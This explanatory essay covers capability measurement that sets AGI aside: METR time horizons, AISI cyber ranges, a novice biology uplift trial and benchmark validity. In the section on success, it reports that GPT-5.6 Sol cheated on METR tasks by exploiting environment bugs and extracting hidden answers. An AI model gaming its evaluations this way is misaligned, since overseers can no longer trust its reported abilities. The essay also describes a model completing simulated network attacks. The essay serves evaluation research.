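None of these parts needs a definition of AGI. The sentence would still make sense if its subject were a junior analyst instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, or a program that only scans for weak passwords, though the program's success rate would be poor. The human experts provide a unit of difficulty. Just as people rate engines in horsepower without deciding how much an engine resembles a horse, AISI can call something a 16-minute task without deciding whether the model that solves it has human-level intelligence.

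### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures software skills in a similar way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its method, which produces a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 ranged from picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, which takes a person three seconds, to programming projects that take a working day or more.
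2. Pay skilled people to attempt them, and time the successful attempts. The geometric mean of those times is the task's length. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.
3. Run each model about eight times on each task and mark every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task.

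The curve is a logistic function, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,\log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is one half. METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of b but not the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses base 2, which is easier to read because halving the task's length adds 1 to the logarithm.

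In late 2025 METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on this set of tasks and estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes. The horizon at 80 per cent was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These two figures determine the slope. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so b times log₂(289/27) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4:

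$$b=\frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)}\approx\frac{1.386}{3.42}\approx 0.41$$

Since e to the power 0.41 is about 1.5, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by one and a half. That gives the following predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
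| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |

Opus 4.5's success rate falls very gradually as jobs get longer. Splitting a five-hour job in half raises the chance of success only from 50 per cent for the whole job to 60 per cent for each half, and a user who needs the model to be right nine times in ten would have to give it seven-minute jobs. The model still has some chance of completing a ten-hour job. Success rates fell more steeply for earlier models. Kwa and colleagues found that those models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, whereas for Opus 4.5 the ratio is nearly eleven.

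The 50 per cent success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure will therefore help with some tasks and waste money on others, and the horizon can't be used to tell which. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and METR finds that models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

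The slope also depends on how the fit handles failures on easy tasks. METR (2026) published an experiment with the data for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model. Like other models, it occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial, and such failures flatten the fitted logistic curve. The experimenter altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50 per cent horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered record was strictly better. The table above is therefore a rough guide to Opus 4.5, especially near the top, where the estimated chance of success depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

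The choice of tasks matters even more. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 minutes to 1,268 minutes (more than 21 hours), mainly because the suite had so few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes. GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models themselves had not changed, and METR attributed most of the differences to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller part to a new harness.

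Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks. "Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about five hours" is therefore incomplete without the tasks, just as "the train takes about five hours" is incomplete without the destination. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

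### Novices in a laboratory

The models in METR's tests work alone, whereas many deployed systems are useful only if the user asks for the right thing and can recognize a good answer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested model and user together in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Language models do well on written biology tests, which has led to worries that they could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. The researchers wanted to know whether the models would help novices in an actual laboratory.

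Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff taught them safety but no technique. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

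Before the trial began, the researchers chose their main outcome, which was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

The trial was too small to show that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. The tasks proved much harder, and with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter to their more than doubling it.

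The other results lean towards a modest benefit. On the task of growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without, a difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised only after seeing how rare success was. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Together, the results are decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 and weak evidence for a small one.

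Two things may explain why models that do so well on tests helped so little. For one of the tasks, they frequently suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a novice may not have known enough to notice. Some participants also made limited use of what was available. For example, four in ten never showed a model a photograph of their work. But the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have helped. Participants in both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource.

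The trial compares novices who have a model with novices who don't. Comparing the first group with trained biologists would have shown how far those novices fall short of experts, but not how much the model helped them. The difference a model makes to the people who will use it is what matters for misuse and for most decisions about buying software. Deciding whether these models were AGI would not have changed either percentage.

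The result also comes from older models. METR had already measured several newer ones by the time it appeared in February 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could do.

### A simulated network

AISI also studies the risk of cyberattacks by having models attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one range, "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

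Counting completed steps and counting completed attacks are both reasonable ways to score a model, but they give different impressions. Mythos Preview completed 69 per cent of the steps and 30 per cent of the attacks. Steps are more useful for comparing models, because all the earlier models would score zero on completed attacks. The owner of a network may care more about how often an attacker finishes, though one who gets two thirds of the way could presumably still do some damage.

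AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference alone is weak evidence of improvement. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, their results would differ at least that much by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so it was probably better. Both versions were called Claude Mythos Preview, so a report that gives only a model's public name may not identify which version the researchers tested.

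The test conditions made the attacker's job easier. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but is not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. That conclusion is narrow, but a small company with neglected security can act on it.

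### What counts as success

Researchers who leave out AGI still have to define things. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the 50 per cent horizon in three ways:

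| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same runs. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

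Suppose two engineers have read the records of every run, and one says that Sol "can do" a certain 20-hour task while the other denies it. Under Chalmers's elimination test, they would try to state their disagreement without using "can do". They may find they agree that the program passed the automatic check because Sol stole the answer, in which case their dispute about the task was verbal. They may still disagree about whether Sol could have solved the problem honestly if cheating had been impossible. To find out, METR would have to fix the bug and run the task again.

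The right way to count cheating depends on what the figure is for. A customer who wants working software should count it as failure, because a program that passes its tests by stealing the answers is no use to them. Someone who wants to know whether a model can get round restrictions should pay close attention to the successful cheats, since they are examples of that ability. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

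A model's time horizon also depends on which humans are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that on a small set of real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon in contractor time would be about 7 to 24 minutes for someone who knows the code, and a firm that had its best programmer in mind would expect far too much of the model. METR therefore advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

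These choices resemble the ones that divide definitions of AGI, where people also disagree about which humans to compare against, which tasks to include and how much reliability to require. The choices are easier to handle here because each affects one figure, and researchers can report the result under every option. A reader who disagrees with METR's treatment of cheating can use another row of the table. A table like that would be much harder to publish for AGI, because the definitions differ in almost every respect at once and nobody has built the tests that several of them require.

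### From the tested model to the product

The model that researchers test is often not quite the same as the system that people use. Some differences make the deployed system more capable and others make it less so, so a test result can understate or overstate what that system can do.

Safeguards usually make the product less capable than the tested model, at least for dangerous work. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that detect and block hazardous requests. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one it called "railfree". Testing such versions is sensible if the worry is that somebody will get around the safeguards, but it does not measure what an ordinary subscriber would get. Hong and colleagues would have to repeat their trial with the classifiers on to find that out.

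Tools can make the product more capable. AISI uses a simple harness for its shorter cybersecurity tasks and says that a stronger one would produce better results. METR found that changing the harness on its original tasks raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 but lowered the one for OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78. The confidence intervals are wide, so some of this could be noise, though METR did find a statistically significant difference in o3's scores. A company that builds a product around a model may spend months adjusting the harness to one kind of work, which METR has no reason to do.

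Performance also depends on how much is spent on running the model. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter tasks and up to 100 million for an attack on a range, and it found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the upper limit. A product with a small budget per request may never reach the published performance, and a determined user with a large budget could exceed it.

The cost of checking can matter more than the success rate. Suppose a programmer costs £40 an hour, and her firm gives Opus 4.5 a job that would take her 27 minutes, or £18. The attempt costs £4, and her 15 minutes of checking cost £10. One attempt in five fails, and she then does the job herself. The average cost is £14 plus a fifth of £18, or £17.60, so the firm saves 40p. Now suppose the job would take her 289 minutes, or about £193. The attempt costs £20, checking takes an hour, and half the attempts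 fail. The average cost is £60 plus half of £193, or about £156, so the firm saves about £36. The firm saves more on the job with the lower success rate, as long as she catches the failures. Automatic scoring catches failures for free in a test, but an office has to pay someone to find them.

Real work is also messier than METR's test tasks, which come with complete instructions and a clear way to tell whether the answer is right. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence about how far models could speed up AI research. One of the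 new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI models. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. METR's own warnings give reason to expect some gap, since the companies cover different tasks and judge success differently, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. But anyone using METR's chart to predict how much office work a model will take over has good reason to look at the companies' records instead, bearing in mind that the companies decide what to release. Naam notes that Anthropic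 has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

A report on a deployed system therefore has to include more than a test result. It should give the exact model version and the date, because a new version can be released under the old name. It should describe the safeguards, tools and spending limits that users actually have. It should also say who the users are, how much training they have had, and what they would do without the system, since comparing it with a novice using a search engine is different from comparing it with a specialist who can ask a colleague. Finally, it should count the time people spend checking the output and the errors they miss. Missed errors are probably the hardest to count, because someone has to recheck work that everyone thought was finished.

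## Do capability measurements assume general intelligence anyway?

The most serious objection to setting the AGI debate aside is that capability measurements may already assume general intelligence. A score is useful only if it predicts how a system will do on tasks that nobody tested, and that prediction needs some theory of how abilities carry over from one task to another. For example, an insurer might want to use a model's 90 per cent score on a reasoning test to predict how well it would answer complaints about burst pipes, which the test didn't cover. If the theory is that a model which reasons well in one setting will reason well in others, it looks a lot like a belief in general intelligence. Researchers could then avoid the word "AGI" and still rely on that belief whenever they call a score a measure of "reasoning".

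Chalmers's elimination test doesn't answer this objection, because the assumption can be stated without the disputed word. Two people could agree about every answer the model gave and still disagree about how it will handle the complaints. The insurer's forecast would also probably change if someone proved that the model could do anything a competent adult can. The strength of the objection depends on whether the theory has to cover every kind of mental work or only letters to an insurer.

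### What a score is supposed to measure

Psychologists have long had this problem, because they can't directly observe traits such as reasoning ability. They call such a trait a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a conclusion about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths word problems.

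GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model answers the problems briefly and gets a mark when its answer exactly matches the correct one. But it also has to read the question and do the arithmetic, so it can lose marks even when its reasoning is sound. GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator for this reason. Contamination, where a model has been trained on the test questions, can also raise its score without better reasoning. This probably happened with some models, because scores drop significantly on newly written questions of the same kind.

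Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but they are more cautious about using it to draw conclusions about "logical reasoning". A high score could be good evidence that a model can do a child's maths homework but poor evidence that it can find the flaw in a contract.

Even a conclusion about maths can be broader than the test supports. The AIME, an American competition exam, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. Language models struggle with larger numbers, and a test made only of AIME questions would not reveal this.

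*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). For example, if a maths benchmark predicts spelling scores as well as it predicts other maths scores, it may not be measuring anything specific to maths.

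### Faulty tests

Researchers often skip this work. In a study by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

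These figures do not show that the scores are wrong, since a good test can be poorly justified. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and when two of its experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Still, benchmark creators often do not explain why their scores should matter.

A realistic benchmark can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs from 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a bug report and the code, and its fix counts only if it passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review a larger collection and keep 500 problems that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of those 500 problems were flawed.

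The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. For example, one problem's hidden tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for fixes to additional bugs that the model had not been told about.

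The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were hard for its model and therefore more likely to be faulty. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, even a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so models would have had only about 3 points left to gain, rather than 19.

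Contamination had meanwhile pushed scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One had hidden tests that required a setting the task didn't explicitly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the later software release that introduced the setting. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of one problem, along with the official fix, from the problem's identification number alone. OpenAI found signs of such recall in every model it probed. It didn't work out how many points recall added, so the overall score includes an unknown gain from recall as well as an unknown penalty.

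A programmer therefore can't tell from a SWE-bench score alone how well a model will help with next month's bugs. This supports the objection that a score needs interpreting. But OpenAI found the benchmark's faults by reading its tests and checking what models had memorized, and neither required an opinion about general intelligence.

### A general factor across models

Scores on different benchmarks also support the objection, because they rise and fall together, much as people's scores on mental tests do. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single ability, g, explains the correlations in people's scores. As Krakauer recounts, the correlations are well established but their cause is not. A rival theory from 1916 holds that scores correlate because each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. People can therefore accept g as a summary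 of test scores without believing that it causes them.

Researchers look for such a factor in language models by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Suppose they test a group of models on maths, coding and law, and every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.8\\0.8&1&0.8\\0.8&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

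All three benchmarks are related in the same way, so the best sum weights them equally. Each row of the table adds up to 2.6, which is the amount of variation the first factor carries. The total is 3, one unit for each benchmark, so the first factor carries 2.6/3, or 87 per cent. The other two factors carry 0.2 each. With n benchmarks and the same correlation r between every pair, the first factor's share is:

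$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The first factor can account for 87 per cent of the variation even if there is no single ability behind it. Suppose that skills at maths, coding and law do not depend on one another, but developers work on all three, so each year's models are better at everything. If release date accounts for 80 per cent of the variation on each benchmark, and the remaining variation is unrelated across benchmarks, then every pair has a correlation of 0.8 and the first factor again accounts for 87 per cent. Among models released on the same day, though, the correlation would be zero, and a model's maths score would not help predict its law score. Scale can have the same effect as date, because larger models trained on more text tend to do better in most subjects.

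Krakauer checked how much of the pattern was due to date. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. The 90 per cent share mentioned earlier comes from the 19 models with results for all five of his core benchmarks. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and measured how far each model was above or below it. The first factor's share fell to 77 per cent. The average correlation was now 0.71, and for five benchmarks the formula above gives the same share:

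$$\frac{1+4\times0.71}{5}\approx0.77$$

Date therefore explains some of the pattern but far from all of it. A model that does better at maths than others of its time also tends to do better at coding. Scale or money could still explain this, since both differ a great deal between models of the same date. A company that can afford good training data for maths can presumably afford it for coding too.

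Krakauer also argues that there are trade-offs underneath the general factor, so that models gain one ability at the expense of another. When he subtracts the factor from the scores, seven of the ten correlations become negative, and the average is −0.24. But the subtraction itself causes most of this. His five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark means negative ones elsewhere. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. More interestingly, two pairs stay positive despite this: competition maths with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks. This suggests some narrower groups of abilities, though 19 models is a small sample.

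Even a perfect correlation would not show that any one model is general. Take three imaginary models:

| Model | Maths | Law | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 1 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 2 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 3 |

Every pair of columns has a correlation of exactly 1, so a single factor accounts for all the variation, even though none of the models can drive. Correlations depend on how the models differ from each other, not on how good any of them is. Conversely, if every model could do everything equally well, there would be no general factor to find because the models would not differ.

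The insurer can therefore use a general factor to help decide which of two models to try first, but not to establish that the better one is good enough to write to customers. Psychologists have evidence that g predicts people's job performance. Correlations between benchmarks don't provide that kind of evidence for models, because they only link one test to another.

### One scale for every model

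The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, turns the idea of a general factor into a single number for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, it combines 41 benchmarks so that people can compare models even when older ones were tested on easier benchmarks. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. If some pupils sit both, their results show how much harder one exam is, and everyone can then be placed on the same scale.

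*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all these values together from the published results. It sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the size of a point is arbitrary.

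For example, the ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. GPT-5 is 4.6 points above that. ARC-AGI has an α of 0.21, which gives GPT-5 an expected score of 72 per cent, while WeirdML has an α of 0.08, which gives it 59 per cent. The expected scores for a model at 140 are 25 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML.

This formula includes the disputed assumption. It gives each model one capability value for all 41 benchmarks, so a test-taker with a higher expected score than another on any benchmark must have a higher expected score on all of them. That can't be right when comparing a person who solves every visual puzzle but has to guess at graduate chemistry with a model that does the reverse. The assumption works better among language models. Epoch AI compared the model rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation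 of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, which is a small difference by the standard of discriminant validity. Epoch also warns that benchmarks whose results cover many years of models will correlate more for that reason alone.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for this agreement. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves results on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

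The post leans slightly towards the contingent world. After the general factor, Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models tend to be relatively good at acting on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced maths, which fits what people take to be Anthropic's priorities. If work on one area doesn't improve the others, abilities may be fairly separate. However, the second pattern is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

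In the deep world, almost any improvement in a model's scores suggests that it will also do better on the insurer's complaint letters. In the contingent world, it will do better on them only if the developer trained it on something similar. Anyone who uses a broad score to predict performance on an unrelated job is therefore assuming something close to the deep world, whether or not they mention AGI. They are not assuming that the model is AGI, because a single ability could underlie all the scores of a model that is far worse than people at everything.

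### Performance and competence

What a model will do outside a test also depends on why it succeeded or failed there. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses Noam Chomsky's distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. For example, a person who gets lost in a very long sentence usually knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

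Babies seem to know that things fall, and to drop their favourite toys only because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them an object floating in the air with nothing holding it up, they stare at it for longer, as though surprised. Other failures reflect a real lack of ability. Researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language, in case apes fail to speak only because their throats are the wrong shape, but he never learned its grammar.

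Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to allow for this sort of obstacle. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to suit each of them. One image-recognition program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. By contrast, nine image-recognition networks did little better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone argues that none of the three adjustments explains this difference, so it probably reflected something those networks lacked.

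Language models need to be tested with the same care. Bean and colleagues found that 21 per cent of benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can be difficult in itself. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket may get no marks. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately or allowing retries. Comparing a model that has a search engine with a person who doesn't has the opposite fault, because it favours the model.

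The comparison also needs a realistic human baseline. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for the bias of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The insurer should compare the model's letters with the ones its staff actually send, including those they write when tired, rather than with what an ideal employee would write.

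A model can also perform well without the competence a test is meant to measure, for example by remembering a fix from SWE-bench. Researchers therefore need some idea of what produced a result to decide whether it will carry over. But the competences in these examples are specific, such as knowing grammar or recognising that two shapes are the same. Firestone treats whether a machine works like a human mind as a separate question from whether it is truly intelligent.

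### Testing on the job itself

Someone who sets the AGI question aside can accept most of the objection and reply that decisions about deployed systems usually need only a local theory of generalisation, meaning a reason to think that the tested tasks resemble the ones the system will face. Testing the system on its intended use can often provide that reason.

Suppose the insurer receives 40,000 complaints a year. It picks 300 of last year's at random, has the model draft a reply to each, and asks experienced staff to judge the drafts. They accept 276, or 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 89 to 95 per cent. Generalising from the 300 drafts to all 40,000 complaints depends on random sampling, as in an opinion poll. It would be equally sound if the replies came from a person or from a large stock of standard letters.

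The insurer does have to assume that next year's complaints will resemble last year's, that the provider won't change the model, and that its staff judge letters well. None of these assumptions is about general intelligence, and the insurer can check each one, for example by repeating the exercise every month with new complaints.

Published benchmarks rarely offer this kind of assurance. Bean and colleagues found that only about 17 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed included any questions chosen at random from a defined set. Buyers will often learn more by testing a model on a few hundred of their own documents than from a famous benchmark with thousands of questions.

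This reply works well when the buyer can sample the tasks in advance, the work doesn't change much, and the errors that matter are common enough to count. Rare errors are harder to measure. Even if none of the 300 drafts promised a customer money that the insurer didn't owe, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 400 such letters a year. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 10,000, staff would have to read about 30,000 drafts without finding one. The insurer could have someone check every letter that mentions money. Otherwise, it has to rely on a theory about when and why the model makes this mistake.

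The reply also fails when nobody can sample the real tasks. A developer has to decide whether to release an assistant to the public before it can study what people ask the assistant to do. Researchers may also deliberately avoid the real task when it is dangerous. The biology trial described earlier used laboratory tasks that modelled part of the work of producing a virus, so any conclusion about an actual attack depends on how well skill at those tasks carries over.

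Forecasts about future models need the broadest theory, because neither the model nor, in many cases, the job exists yet. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data, to see whether the results still follow the general factor. This could show whether the deep or the contingent explanation is closer to the truth. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks would count as unusual.

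## Why do some researchers want the term dropped altogether?

Some researchers not only avoid the term AGI when measuring a model's abilities but also object to how others use it, though their objections differ. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wants people to retire the word itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the website AI Snake Oil, want businesses and governments to stop treating AGI as an event to plan around. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating it as the main goal of their field. Someone can accept one of these positions without the others. A finance ministry, for instance, could keep the word in its reports and still refuse to base a budget on the date AGI arrives.

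### A direction from a distance

In a 2026 essay, Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She doesn't object to fuzziness as such, since love, justice and freedom are fuzzy too. When AI systems could only read zip codes, detect card fraud or filter spam, the term AGI pointed listeners roughly towards something much more capable and less specialised. It hardly mattered whether the speaker meant a machine that could do most paid work or one that could learn as quickly as a person, because both were so far away.

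She thinks the best systems now satisfy some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its capabilities are uneven, it could meet some definitions long before others. She describes three people who believe they are discussing the same thing. One means o3 with its tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. In her view, "AGI" stopped being a useful term as early as 2022, when the first version of ChatGPT turned out to be general in a way no earlier AI had been, but below human level in most respects.

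People usually keep using a word even when some cases are unclear. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they still use "life" because they agree about cats and stones. The term "AGI" is unusual because the systems people most want to discuss are all hard cases. Spam filters clearly aren't AGI, but nobody is debating whether they are. If Toner is right about this, the term may become clear again once some system meets every definition, though by then people will probably need words for the differences between such systems.

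Her argument is weaker against speakers who define AGI when they use the term. Chalmers's subscripts would be enough to distinguish what the three people in her example mean by it. She could answer that audiences remember the word but forget the definition. That seems plausible, but she doesn't estimate how often it happens.

Toner identifies two things people use the word for, and suggests a replacement for each. Some people use it to predict a phase change, as in "once we have AGI, everything will be different". They should name the milestone they have in mind and explain why it would make the difference. Her examples are:

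- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly build better ones
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore do without them
- AI that is conscious or otherwise matters morally, which should change how people treat it

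Other people use the word to say that AI still has a long way to go. They can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence" if they need a single term. She recommends that people who expect AI to transform the world describe vivid outcomes, such as everyone being dead or civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

The four milestones are not equally clear. Engineers could check for self-sufficiency by listing what an AI system depends on, such as power stations, chip factories and repairs, and seeing which of these still need people. "As adaptable as humans" leaves open, as "AGI" does, which humans are meant and what they have to adapt to. Consciousness is at least as hard to agree about as AGI. Even the vaguer milestones improve on "AGI", though, because each raises only one question. Somebody worried about unemployment and somebody worried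 about machine suffering would at least notice that they were discussing different things.

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answered this kind of criticism with an analogy to driving. A destination can have unclear boundaries and still give distant travellers a real direction to head in. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London will reach a point where it is debatable whether they have arrived. Some people would count reaching the orbital motorway as arriving, while others would count only Trafalgar Square. The road signs in Yorkshire are still meaningful, and a passenger who predicted that morning that they would be in London by evening still made a real prediction.

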